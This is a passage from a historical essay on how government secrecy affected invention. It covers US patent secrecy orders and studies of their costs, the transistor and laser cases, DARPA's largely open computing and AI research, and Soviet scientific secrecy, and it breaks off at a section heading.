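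| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

New secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024. The Navy asked for 168, up from 55 the year before, and the Air Force for 113, up from 43. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), by a patent attorney, puts the total for 2025 at 6,543, with 18 new orders on private inventors, but gives no source.

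Defenders of the system can point out that it affects a tiny share of inventions. Squires (2026), the patent office's director, told Congress that the office received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2 percent more than the year before. Even the 356 secrecy orders issued in 2024 therefore amounted to roughly one in 1,300 applications. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a lower figure of about 50 orders out of 600,000 applications a year. That count is too low, since the office issued more than 50 orders in every year from 2015 to 2024 except 2020.

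The Federation of American Scientists (2016) noted that most secrecy orders cover inventions developed with government support. From 2020 to 2024, only 76 of the 674 new orders were imposed on private inventors, but that share varies a lot. In 2018 it was 43 out of 85. Just over half of the new orders from 2020 to 2024 were of the mildest type, which mainly restricts exports.

However, an average over all applications understates the risk to a company that works on radar or missile guidance, because its applications are much more likely to receive a secrecy order than a toymaker's.

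The government has lifted few secrecy orders in recent years, contrary to the other common defense, that it lifts most of them in time. That was true of the Second World War, when it lifted nearly all of them together at the end. Over the ten years through 2024, counting the earlier figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, the government issued 1,195 orders and rescinded 244. On average, it rescinded fewer than one in 200 of the orders in force each year. In each of those years, the total rose by exactly the number of new orders minus the number rescinded, so no orders ended in any other way, such as by expiring at the one-year limit.

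Some of these orders may do little harm because the inventions are obsolete or have only military buyers. Nobody outside the government can check this because the applications are secret.

### What secrecy did to later invention

A 2016 Financial Advisor article said there was no clear evidence that the act was holding back technology. It quoted Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who followed the inventions the government released and found most of them "fairly mundane". Two later studies give more reason for concern.

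*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) studies the more than 11,000 applications that the patent office ordered secret during the Second World War. The orders were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Because nearly all the orders ended at the same time, an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross could therefore compare inventions kept secret for different lengths of time.

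Other inventors built less on the inventions that stayed secret longest. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), drawing on an earlier version of the study, reported that later patents cited secret patents filed in 1945 about 15 percent more often than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. This gap alone doesn't prove that secrecy was the cause, since inventions from 1945 may also have been more useful to postwar industry.

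Gross also found that companies moved their patenting away from the affected technologies after receiving orders, and that the change lasted until at least 1960. According to VoxEU, it was especially strong among companies outside the wartime research effort. Companies also couldn't sell products based on the secret inventions until the orders ended.

The orders seem to have kept information out of print. Gross took new technical terms from the titles of secret patents and searched for them in other patents and in the wider literature. The terms rarely appeared until after the war. But scientists in fields such as radar were also keeping quiet for other reasons, so the orders may be only part of the explanation. The test also can't show what enemy spies learned.

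Wartime secrecy orders are an imperfect guide to peacetime ones. During the war, the government issued thousands of orders in a few years, concentrated in the most active fields, so they could affect whole industries. Today it issues no more than a few hundred, mostly for inventions it helped fund. The total harm is probably much smaller now, but the harm per invention could be greater because a modern order can last for decades, while nearly all the wartime orders ended with the war (Halpern's was an exception).

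de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied the 1951 act itself. They matched inventions that had been under secrecy orders with comparable ones that had not, and counted the later inventions that built on each. They measured this both by citations and by how closely the text of later patents resembled the original. de Rassenfosse and colleagues found a large negative relationship between secrecy orders and later inventions. It persisted after the government lifted the orders, and they described the result as "a lost generation of inventions".

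Some drop during the secret period is almost automatic, since people can't build on a patent they can't read. But the lasting gap suggests that releasing an invention late doesn't make up for the delay, perhaps because other engineers have already moved on to different approaches.

This study is closer to present conditions than Gross's, but it has two weaknesses. Researchers can track an invention only after the government releases it, and the thousands still under orders may differ from those released. Matching also can't account for everything that made officials choose one invention over another. A missile part may have few civilian uses, and so few later inventions that build on it, whether or not it is secret.

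Together, the two studies are good evidence that secrecy orders slow later work on the inventions they cover. They don't show that the system does more harm than good overall, because neither estimates the value of what the secrecy protected.

### Inventions that nobody patents

The act applies only to people who seek a patent. Officials learn that a private invention exists from its patent application, which a company never files if it keeps the invention as a trade secret. According to Courthouse News, the Federation of American Scientists considers not applying for a patent the only way for inventors to avoid the risk of an order.

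A company needs a patent if competitors can take its product apart and copy it. A manufacturing process is much easier to hide, because customers see only the finished product, so a company can more easily protect it without a patent. The Invention Secrecy Act is therefore weakest for design and manufacturing know-how, which the Bucy report of 1976 treated as the most important knowledge to protect.

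The orders may encourage companies to avoid patents. Gross's results are consistent with this, though companies that patented less in the affected fields may simply have done less research there. When a company chooses secrecy, competitors and other researchers can't learn from the invention, much as they can't under a secrecy order. The government can still use export rules to stop the company from sharing the technology with foreigners, but it can't learn about the invention from a patent application.

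## Corporate laboratories under military classification

During the Cold War, an American company might keep a research result quiet for any of three reasons. It could hold the result as a trade secret, which it was free to publish or license. It could accept a classified contract, under which the sponsor decided whether to release the work. Or the government could impose secrecy on research that the company had funded itself.

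Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the AT&T telephone monopoly, knew from experience that the government could keep a company's patent application secret. After news of nuclear fission reached New York in 1939, two Bell physicists, James Fisk and William Shockley, calculated how much uranium a reactor would need. AT&T's manufacturing company, Western Electric, applied for a patent, and the patent office kept the application secret until after the war. Their colleague Walter Brattain said in an interview (Weiner 1974, *Walter Brattain*) that it turned out to have the earliest date of all the reactor applications. Western Electric withdrew it anyway, partly to avoid a dispute with the people who had built reactors.

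Company secrecy and military secrecy also affected each other. Bell kept the transistor confidential until the company was ready to publish, which left the military one week to object. Gordon Gould, who designed an early laser, disclosed the design he had kept secret to get military funding, and then lost access to his notebooks.

### The transistor is announced

In December 1947, Walter Brattain and John Bardeen placed two metal contacts very close together on a piece of germanium and found that a weak signal at one produced a stronger signal at the other. Their research, which the military had not funded, produced the transistor, a device that could amplify signals much more efficiently than a bulky vacuum tube.

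Bell kept the transistor confidential for six months, using the group's earlier research topic, "surface states", as a code name. At a physics meeting in January 1948, a Purdue University researcher told Brattain that it might help to put a second contact on the germanium close to the first. Bardeen and Brattain had already done that experiment. Brattain said it sounded like a good experiment and walked away. A member of the Purdue group later told him that they had had no idea of the transistor, but the group may have been one experiment away from it. Bell probably couldn't have kept its lead for long, whatever the military decided about classification.

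On June 23, 1948, Bell's research director, Ralph Bown, showed the transistor to military officers, according to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999). He told them that reporters would see the same demonstration the following week and did not ask for permission. Brattain explained that if Bell had asked whether to classify the transistor, the officers would have been afraid to say no. Bell therefore left it to them to raise the question. Bell also felt a duty to inform the Defense Department, and officers who first read about the transistor in a newspaper would have had grounds to complain.

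Some people in the services thought the transistor should stay secret at least until someone understood what it could do, but nobody told Bell to stop its announcement. The military claimed that one of its laboratories had a similar device and asked to join the announcement. Bown and Shockley hurried to Washington, where Shockley quickly showed that the other device was nothing like a transistor. Bell held its press conference on June 30.

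Bell had no contract with the services for this work, so it is unclear what legal power they could have used to classify it. Brattain was sure that the company would have tried to fight a classification order. The officers said nothing, so the dispute never arose and the case set no precedent on whether the military could classify a private invention.

### Licensing the manufacturing methods

Bell published the physics of the transistor in 1948 but did not fully disclose how to make one until 1952. In the meantime it gave away samples. Weiner found that Brattain's files listed more than 300 transistors that Bell had handed out by about 1950. Brattain recalled that universities got theirs more or less free.

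Western Electric began selling licenses to make transistors in 1951, in response to demand from rival electronics companies and the military, according to the Linda Hall Library. Bell held two symposia for licensees, which IEEE-USA dates to September 1951 and April 1952. The first did not cover how to fabricate transistors, according to merjet46 (2019), a blogger summarizing the history *Crystal Fire*. In 1952 the licensees toured a Western Electric plant, and Bell then published a comprehensive description of its manufacturing methods, including a powerful way of purifying germanium that the company had kept to itself for almost two years.

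The military wanted both secrecy and several suppliers, and Bell found it hard to provide both. Officials could have classified the methods and shared them only with cleared contractors, but each new supplier would then have needed cleared staff and a secure plant. The services also needed the product soon. By 1952, Western Electric and a few other firms had made about 90,000 transistors of the original type and sold most of them to the military, according to History of Computer Communications.

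GSI, which searched for oil and gas with sound waves, was among the companies that took up the transistor. According to American Scientist's *How the Transistor Shaped Music*, GSI's executive vice president, Patrick Haggerty, had run electronics production for the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics. GSI became Texas Instruments, where J. Fred Bucy worked. Bucy's 1976 report urged the government to guard manufacturing know-how of this kind.

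The Corson panel used the transistor as its example of the benefits of openness, but Bell released the manufacturing knowledge first to companies that had paid for licenses. This release is better evidence for wide licensing than for open publication.

### The 1956 consent decree

Antitrust law gave Bell another reason to share its work and license it generously. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949, charging that it had shut competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The suit came too late to explain the 1948 announcement, but it was pending when Bell held its symposia.

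The antitrust case against AT&T ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T had to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones. In exchange, it could keep making telephone equipment and running the telephone system, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* by Schnitzer, Watzinger and colleagues.

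*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, a 2017 working paper by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, estimated that the decree's free licenses increased later inventions building on Bell's patents by 17 percent, mainly through young and small companies. The version published in 2020 compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners and found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. AT&T still dominated that industry, which probably left newcomers with little to gain.

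Anyone could already read Bell's patents, so the decree removed only the price of using them and the threat of a lawsuit. The 17 percent is therefore not an estimate of the harm classification would have done. It also covers Bell's patents in general rather than the transistor alone.

### Gordon Gould and the classified laser

A laser pumps energy into the atoms of a material between two mirrors. Light bouncing between the mirrors triggers the atoms to emit more light in step with it, building an intense, narrow beam. Gould, then a graduate student at Columbia University, wrote down a design in a notebook and had it notarized on November 13, 1957. Charles Townes, a Columbia professor, and Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs were working on the same idea. They published their design in December 1958, after AT&T had applied for a patent.

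Gould left Columbia without his doctorate and joined TRG, a company of about 100 people funded mostly by military contracts. He told Bromberg (1983), in *Interview of Gordon Gould*, that he got time to work on the laser by asking for a day off each week to finish his thesis. But TRG's president, Lawrence Goldmuntz, wanted a description of any inventions Gould had brought with him, so that the company and Gould could settle who owned them. Gould eventually showed him a notebook on the laser. The notebook became the basis for a patent application and a proposal to the Pentagon.

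In early 1959, TRG asked the new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) for $300,000. ARPA was interested in beam weapons, among other uses, and awarded $999,000 for a secret program to build working lasers, according to Bromberg's *The Birth of the Laser* (1988).

It is hard to see what the secrecy was meant to protect. Townes and Schawlow had already published the basic concept, and ARPA had sent out Gould's proposal for evaluation without classifying it. The Los Angeles Times (1987) attributed the Pentagon's interest to hopes for a "death ray". Hecht, in *The First Time the Laser Was Classified*, notes that the proposal didn't mention laser weapons. He traces the decision to a 1959 argument between ARPA and Bell Labs, and says the dispute delayed both sides' work.

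Gould now needed a clearance to work on his own project. He had belonged to a Marxist study group in the 1940s, and the Pentagon turned him down. According to the Los Angeles Times, the government classified and confiscated his notebooks. His colleagues could tell him nothing about their results, which The Independent says hampered the project.

Bell's managers feared that the Pentagon would go on to classify all laser research. Hecht reports in *The Discovery of the Laser* that they encouraged one of their physicists, Ali Javan, to describe his work at a June 1959 conference and in a journal. Eleven years after the transistor briefing, Bell was again publishing early to make classification pointless. At the same conference, Gould presented some unclassified calculations but was vague about TRG's program.

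Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories built the first laser on May 16, 1960, using a ruby rod and a photographic flashlamp. TRG's classified project could use open results like this one even though it couldn't contribute any. Working from press reports, TRG built its own ruby laser within three weeks of the Hughes press conference in July.

Secrecy was probably not the only reason TRG lost the race, and may not have been the main one. Gould recalled that Schawlow visited TRG and said that ruby was too inefficient ever to work. TRG immediately stopped work on it. Maiman mistrusted the published figure of about 1 percent for ruby's efficiency, measured it himself and found it was close to 100 percent. The advice that misled TRG thus came through an open scientific exchange. Bell and Columbia, which were free to discuss their work, also finished behind Hughes. Columbia's team had chosen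 potassium vapor, which darkened the glass tube and attacked its seals.

Still, Gould's exclusion deprived TRG of the person who knew the design best. This may well have slowed the project, though nobody can say by how much. Classification is less likely to explain his long wait for a patent. Townes and Schawlow had applied before him, and he received his first laser patent only in 1977, after years of litigation.

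### Separating classified and commercial work

At TRG, staff with security clearances worked on lasers, while Gould, who lacked one, worked on unclassified projects such as a millimeter-wave amplifier. A small company with one large secret contract had few other ways to divide the work. Gould returned to lasers after the government declassified the contract.

Hughes Aircraft was also a military contractor, but in 1954 it combined its electron tube and microwave laboratories into a central research laboratory, separate from its other development groups. It also put more emphasis on basic subjects there. Maiman built his laser in this laboratory with company funds, so he could announce the result without first asking a sponsor to declassify it.

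This arrangement also had commercial advantages. Physics Today (1988) describes how defense contractors paid for their own early laser research until they found a military program manager willing to take it over. Fundamental inventions tended to come from this self-funded work, so the companies kept the proprietary rights to them. Once a military program took over, the research could become secret.

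IBM also kept exploratory research apart from product work. It set up a research division in 1956 under Emanuel Piore, a former chief scientist of the Office of Naval Research, and gave its scientists a campus-like center north of New York City. Two of them, Peter Sorokin and Mirek Stevenson, built the second and third types of laser there by the end of 1960. The head of their group wanted a technology that IBM could use, but he also wanted to make the new laboratory's reputation, which required publishing. Bromberg points out that companies offered scientists freedom in research because scientists were scarce in the 1950s.

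Civilian and military science overlapped across these divisions. Bell's researchers consulted with universities, Columbia's laser work had Air Force funding, and Hughes expected to sell whatever it invented to the armed services. Secrecy depended on who had paid for a particular project and on what terms.

### Why the transistor stayed open and TRG's laser did not

The source of the money explains much of the difference. ARPA could classify TRG's project because TRG had accepted an ARPA contract. The officers who saw the transistor had no such contract, and Bell gave them only a week to find another way to stop the announcement.

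The military also had reason to favor openness once a device was ready to use. The services bought most of the early transistors and wanted more companies to make them. In 1960 the Army's research office asked for the TRG work to be declassified because it wanted lasers to guide antitank missiles. ARPA, by contrast, was paying for a device that did not yet exist and might become a weapon.

Chance mattered too. One determined officer could have started a dispute over classifying the transistor in June 1948. If Gould had stayed away from the study group, he could have led TRG's project, and the best-known complaint about its classification would not have arisen.

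Bell's openness also depended on its unusual position. Its income came from telephone service, which the 1956 decree left intact, so it could teach other companies to make transistors for radios and hearing aids without losing telephone customers. TRG had no such protected income, and Gould wanted to profit from the invention itself. Even Bell withheld the germanium method until it had licensees to sell it to.

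According to Physics Today, Hughes had only one real customer, the military. Its managers pressed Maiman to publish because they feared Columbia would announce a laser first. Competition for credit can lead a company to disclose that a device works, but it gives the company little reason to teach rivals how to make the device.

Both stories are also famous because the inventions succeeded. A company that agreed to keep its invention secret would have held no press conference, and historians would be much less likely to hear of it. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* warns that people can cite Bell Labs in support of almost any view of research.

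## Why defense-funded computing and AI research stayed mostly open

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which classified TRG's laser project in 1959, opened a computing office in 1962 and let its researchers publish. The difference is puzzling because the military was paying for both the laser project and most of computing. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, the government supplied roughly three-quarters of the field's funding before 1960. ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972, provided most of the country's funding for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s.

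AI researchers were already publishing before ARPA began funding them. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field, and two of its four organizers came from Bell Labs and IBM. The Air Force paid for nearly all the work on Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in mathematical logic. Two of its creators, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, published a description of it in 1956.

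Nobody has counted how much computing research stayed secret. The National Research Council based its account of AI largely on published work and interviews with laboratory leaders, sources that would reveal little about classified projects. The account is still good evidence about the main university programs, which received most of ARPA's early AI money.

### How the computing office worked

ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, set up the Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962, after President Kennedy called for better command and control, the systems through which commanders gather information and direct their forces. Ruina wanted the office to study basic problems in computing that would eventually help improve those systems. To run it, he hired J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who thought people should work with computers interactively instead of handing them batches of calculations.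 Ruina spent most of his time on missile defense and left Licklider largely alone.

The office made large, multiyear grants, mostly to teams at a few universities. It did not send proposals to outside reviewers. A program manager with an idea had to convince only the heads of the office and of ARPA. Most of these managers were academics on two-year tours. Licklider chose his own successor, Ivan Sutherland, a young computer graphics researcher.

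Other Pentagon research contracts involved close monitoring against detailed specifications. Licklider's office asked for much less, but it did expect researchers to present their results to one another at annual meetings, and it held separate meetings for graduate students. Managers who expected to go back to universities had little reason to impose secrecy rules that their colleagues would have hated.

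The office's budget grew from $9 million in 1962 to $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970. By then the office was paying for most of the Pentagon's basic research in computing and about half of its applied research.

### Time-sharing, the ARPANET and the AI laboratories

Project MAC at MIT received about $25 million from 1963 to 1970. It worked mainly on time-sharing, in which one large computer switches among many users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. ARPA justified the project to the military as command and control research, but Licklider wanted to change how everyone used computers. By 1967, some 20 companies were competing to sell time-sharing services to businesses.

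Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget, or roughly $770,000, on AI, with few specific objectives. If those figures held in 1965, the project took about 15 percent of the office's budget that year, and its AI work about 5 percent. ARPA also supported AI laboratories at Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon) and at Stanford, where extra money in 1965 paid for better computers and five new team projects. Researchers at all three centers could work on reasoning, language and vision without promising an immediate application.

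The ARPANET, which linked computers at different institutions, had four nodes in 1970 and 23 a year later. ARPA demonstrated it publicly in Washington in 1972. The network and a parallel supercomputer called ILLIAC IV together took a significant part of the office's budget that year.

ARPA became more demanding after 1969, when the Mansfield Amendment required military relevance and a new office director, Lawrence Roberts, set up a formal AI program. By the early 1970s more than half of the office's money was for "exploratory development" rather than basic research. The three AI centers had to write more reports and show more tangible results, but they could keep publishing, even when the work was applied.

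### Was the work too far from weapons?

Much of the early AI research was years from any military use. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech recognition in a DARPA program at Carnegie Mellon, went to IBM in 1975 and built a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary. It took about an hour to decode one spoken sentence. It was too slow to use in battle, and an enemy who read about it would have gained little in the near term.

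The technology was still far from military use, but officials had such a use in mind for the research they left open. Licklider argued in 1964 that AI was central to ARPA's mission because advanced command systems would depend on it. The Stanford Research Institute's AI center, founded in 1966, set out to build machines that could gather information "in a hostile environment".

Time-sharing and networking both worked within a few years and had obvious uses in a military headquarters, so distance from weapons can't explain why research on them stayed open either.

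### Did universities insist on openness?

Several of the universities whose researchers ARPA needed refused secret research, but these bans came too late to explain how the office began, since even Stanford's dates from 1969. ARPA could also have sent more of its work to places experienced with military contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman, which both had teams in its 1970s speech program alongside Carnegie Mellon.

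Universities also had a lot to lose by refusing. The federal government supplied the vast majority of their computing research funding, according to the National Research Council.

Universities' insistence on openness mattered more by the 1980s. The Harvard Crimson's *Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip* (1985) reported that Harvard's research office rejected contracts if it could not negotiate the removal of clauses it objected to. In 1981 Harvard had also refused a State Department request to monitor visiting Chinese students. *Optimal Planning and Execution of DoD VLSI Activities* (1982), the report of William Perry's task force on circuit research for the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board, warned that the department would lose some of its most valued research capabilities if it classified campus work.

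### Did the military need suppliers and network users?

ARPA worked hard to turn its research into commercial products, because the Pentagon expected to buy from a larger and better computer industry. It held conferences where academics and company managers discussed topics like time-sharing. In the early 1980s DARPA also gave universities money to buy workstations, and these purchases made up 80 percent of Sun Microsystems' first-year sales. Sun's workstation grew out of a DARPA-funded project at Stanford.

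This is strong evidence that the Pentagon wanted its computing research to spread, but companies can sell products without publishing how they work. IBM did pioneering research on RISC, a simpler and faster kind of processor, but publicized it little and was slow to sell it for fear of hurting its mainframe business. DARPA paid Berkeley and Stanford to develop the same idea, and other companies quickly adopted their designs. The Pentagon's wish for suppliers explains DARPA's choice better than it explains IBM's. It explains little about why AI research was open in the 1960s, when there was no AI industry to buy from.

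ARPA had another reason to include outsiders, since a network is more useful when more people are on it. DARPA's chip-making service, MOSIS, let researchers send designs over the ARPANET and receive finished chips in four to ten weeks. It pooled many designs into one production run, so each new user shared the cost. MOSIS handled 258 projects in 1981 and 1,880 in 1989.

However, a network can have many users and still be closed to the public. MOSIS at first served only DARPA's chip researchers and other defense contractors on the ARPANET, and it opened to a wider group after the National Science Foundation took over its administration in 1982. The need for users explains why researchers shared tools with one another, but not why they published papers that people in the Soviet Union could read.

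### Did officials see a threat?

The evidence that officials saw little danger in computing research is mostly indirect. Ruina focused on missiles, and the computing office was small by Pentagon standards. Its 1965 budget was less than 0.2 percent of the cost of SAGE, the air-defense network the Air Force had finished two years earlier for $8 billion to $12 billion.

Officials did act when they thought a field was sensitive. Congress directed in its defense authorization for fiscal 1980 that a Pentagon program on advanced circuits come under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), according to Physics Today. By then, the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun its campaign to review academic cryptography. Nobody made a similar effort to restrict AI, most likely because AI could not yet do much.

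A sense of threat did not always lead to secrecy. In the early 1980s many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them in chips and computers, and the Japanese government was funding a large program in advanced computing. DARPA responded by spending more on its own research. A country that fears falling behind may make the problem worse by restricting its own researchers.

### SAGE and the codebreaking computers

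SAGE was far more closely tied to a weapon system than anything Licklider funded. It grew out of Whirlwind, an MIT computer that the Navy had ordered for a flight simulator and the Air Force rescued for air defense. At each of SAGE's 23 centers, a computer combined data from more than 100 sources, mostly radars, so that operators could track approaching aircraft. A second computer served as a spare. MIT ran the project at Lincoln Laboratory, its classified facility.

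The computing techniques inside SAGE spread widely, whatever the Air Force kept secret about its defenses. MIT licensed Whirlwind's magnetic-core memory to most of the big computer makers and earned $25 million in royalties from nongovernment sales. IBM used SAGE technology in an airline reservation system. The company that wrote SAGE's software had a policy of not opposing recruiters. By 1963 it had trained more than 10,000 people, and 6,000 of them had left for other businesses.

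The Navy organized its codebreaking work differently, through a private company. In 1946, two engineers who had done cryptography for the Navy during the war founded Engineering Research Associates in Minnesota with several business partners. The Navy moved its computing laboratory there, and the company in effect became that laboratory. It built machines to order, and one participant recalled, "It was not a university atmosphere." The NSA later paid IBM to develop better core memories and supercomputer designs.

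A codebreaking agency has to hide which codes it can read, because its targets would change them if they knew. It therefore has reason to conceal the problems its computers solve, but a general-purpose memory reveals little about those problems. Nuclear weapons work followed the same pattern. ENIAC, the Army's pioneering electronic computer, was first used in 1945 for a hydrogen bomb calculation. Los Alamos later built a computer based on John von Neumann's design at Princeton. The weapons calculations stayed secret, but the design circulated freely, and companies and other government laboratories copied it widely.

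### Two chip programs in one department

That separation was harder to keep with integrated circuits, because the method of making a chip was itself the valuable secret. From the late 1970s, the Pentagon ran two large chip programs with opposite policies on openness.

DARPA's Very Large Scale Integrated Circuits program, which began in 1978, supported university research with only indirect connections to defense, didn't classify the results and put few limits on publication. Its spending rose from less than $15 million in 1979 to more than $93 million in 1982. By contrast, the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) program went through the armed services, required direct military relevance and made contractors submit some papers for review.

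VHSIC's director, Larry Sumney, had drawn the university presidents' protest with his preference for US citizens. The American Institute of Physics estimated at the time that a third of new physics graduate students were not citizens. Sumney told Physics Today that the publication limits, which covered "process or utilization technology", didn't yet affect universities, since all their VHSIC work so far counted as basic research.

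Perry's task force tried to define the boundary more precisely in its Defense Science Board report. It wanted controls on "recipes", the design and manufacturing methods that a rival could not work out by studying a finished chip. Before signing a contract, officials would judge whether the project was likely to produce a recipe. If it might, the researchers could work without restrictions but would have to let the government review their publications. If it clearly would, export controls would apply from the start.

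The recipe test was hard to apply to software. The task force counted chip-design programs as recipes and wanted them under the ITAR until Commerce had better rules, but it also wanted no controls on the results of basic university research. Berkeley researchers funded by DARPA wrote a chip-design program called Caesar and released it into the public domain. Caesar was both a result of university research and a tool for making better chips, so either rule could have applied to it.

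DARPA's open program contributed to Sun, Silicon Graphics and the new RISC processors. VHSIC spent more than $900 million over a decade, and few of its chips reached military systems. VHSIC had to get its chips into weapons through the Pentagon's slow purchasing system, which DARPA's researchers could ignore, so secrecy does not explain most of the gap in results. Still, the comparison shows that the Defense Department could treat the same technology very differently, depending on which office was paying and what it wanted.

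### Strategic Computing moves toward the battlefield

In 1983, DARPA began a ten-year program to build what its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), called "machine intelligence technology" for critical defense problems. In their history of the program, also titled *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) write that Robert Kahn, the head of the computing office, conceived it as a way to fund his professional community. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, persuaded Washington to support it by naming specific military applications. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn thought naming applications was unwise because nobody could predict what the research would produce.

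Cooper gave each service a project. The Army would get a vehicle that drove itself across hostile terrain, the Air Force a computer assistant that responded to a pilot's spoken commands, and the Navy software to advise commanders in battle. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the program's total cost at $1 billion. Nearly half went directly to industry, with timelines and scheduled breakthroughs.

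These conditions favored secrecy more than Licklider's grants had. Defense contractors were used to handling classified work, and a finished battle-management program would have contained details of how the Navy fought. The task force's scheme for VHSIC classified software for military systems.

The general techniques could still stay open. When DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition under the program in 1984, it organized annual tests of researchers' systems on the same material. Groups from AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI took part, and successful methods quickly spread among the participants. A speech recognizer built for a fighter cockpit might need protection, but the methods behind it improved faster when outsiders competed.

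The program aimed for more than the technology could deliver. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history, Gwern judges the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. Officials therefore never had to decide how to handle a general AI method whose publication would immediately give a clear military advantage.

### Which explanations depended on weak AI

Two of the explanations for AI's openness depend heavily on the technology's limits. AI programs were slow and unreliable, so the research was far from use in weapons and officials saw little threat in it. If a university had produced a method in 1975 that let a computer pilot a fighter, the Pentagon would probably have treated it much as it treated advanced circuits a few years later. The method would have been a recipe in the task force's sense if a rival could not work it out from the finished aircraft.

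The military would have wanted a strong commercial industry even if AI had been more capable, because better technology gives the Pentagon more reason to want several suppliers. But that interest supports spreading the technology to American companies, a narrower aim than publishing it for everyone.

The universities' influence could also survive advances in AI, as long as the best researchers stayed on campus and their students needed to publish. That influence was strongest when DARPA could find the same skills in few other places, and it would weaken if the leading work moved to companies. The need for network users is still a reason to keep shared tools and tests open, since these improve as more people use them, but it was never a general reason for openness.

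DARPA's policy also mattered, because it was the main funder and chose people who valued publication. It is no longer the main funder. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* lists $314 million in core AI funding for DARPA in fiscal 2025, compared with $494 million for the National Science Foundation. A program manager with Licklider's views could still keep DARPA's projects open, but could no longer set the rules for most of the field.

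## What secrecy cost Soviet science and computing

Soviet computing also developed with military money, but the government kept nearly all of the work secret. Despite its excellent scientists and generous research funding, the Soviet Union fell far behind the United States in computers, so American defenders of openness could cite it as a warning about secrecy. Secrecy did hold Soviet computing back, but central planning and poor components probably did at least as much damage.

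### How the Soviet system kept secrets

In *Secret Leviathan*, the economic historian Mark Harrison describes a Soviet system in which officials were supposed to disclose secrets only to people who absolutely had to know them. This rule applied between government departments as well as to the public. In 1948 the Interior Ministry refused to confirm the number of labor camp prisoners and guards to the Finance Ministry, which needed the figures to budget for them.

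In every research institute, factory and office, a secret department staffed by party members and supervised by the KGB or its predecessors controlled classified papers. The press referred to military plants only by number, if at all, and the censors hid the existence of some closed cities.

According to Harrison's *Accounting for Secrets* (2013), the Soviet grade "top secret" covered state secrets, the most sensitive of which were also labeled "of special importance". "Secret" covered information whose loss would hurt only one agency. The KGB decided which grade each employee could see, considering family background and political loyalty as well as professional qualifications. It refused about 7 percent of applicants in Soviet Lithuania in 1973, and a refusal could end a scientist's chances of promotion.

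Soviet scientists needed official approval before they could publish, whereas American scientists could usually publish unless an official objected. From about 1930, the Soviet censorship office, Glavlit, checked nearly everything before it went to print. A science journalist who defected in 1966 estimated its staff at 70,000 or more.

Soviet scientists needed permission to travel abroad, and they got foreign journals through official channels. In the 1950s Vladimir Fridkin, an engineer at the Institute of Crystallography, built a photocopier, and colleagues began asking him to copy foreign articles. The KGB had the machine dismantled. A 1947 law had already set long prison terms for disclosing secrets, even by accident. According to *Costing secrecy* (Harrison, 2015), Stalin aimed the law partly at researchers who he thought shared their findings too readily with wartime allies.

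### Rival computers and a classified textbook

In January 1950 a secret decree ordered two rival organizations to each build a large digital computer. The Academy of Sciences was to build the BESM and an industrial ministry was to build the STRELA, and the winner would mass-produce its design. Gerovitch (2001), in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, used Moscow archives to show that the two teams kept important technical details from each other. As late as 1955 one of the Academy's engineers complained that his colleagues knew more about foreign research than about the ministry's.

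The ministry also used secrecy to its own advantage. In 1951 the Academy's Mikhail Lavrent'ev complained that a newspaper article made Soviet computing look ten years behind the American field. The minister complained that the same article revealed too much, and the authorities tightened controls on the press. In 1954 the ministry blocked a public announcement of the BESM computer. The Soviet Union disclosed its digital computers at a conference in West Germany in October 1955, before it told its own public.

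Secrecy also hurt students. In 1949 Fedor Maiorov, who headed a computing department at a Moscow institute, submitted the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers. He had used only published sources, some of them foreign, and left out the details of Soviet machines, but the censors blocked its publication. After two years he appealed to the Communist Party's Central Committee, which ruled that only the military publisher could print it, as a classified book.

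The armed forces also took most of the computing time. The Academy's computing center, set up in 1955, was the only one of the decade that was nominally civilian. A commission recommended reserving at least 20 percent of its time for unclassified problems, but the commission's members, all leading defense researchers, largely ignored the recommendation. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko recalled that nuclear weapons scientists used the BESM by day and rocket designers used it by night, while astronomers might get five minutes.

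Designers eventually built separate machines for the military and civilian sectors. In 1958 Lebedev's institute, which had designed the BESM, finished the M-40, a missile-defense computer that could perform 40,000 operations a second. A few months later it completed the M-20, a general-purpose machine that ran at half that speed.

### Kitov's plan for a shared network

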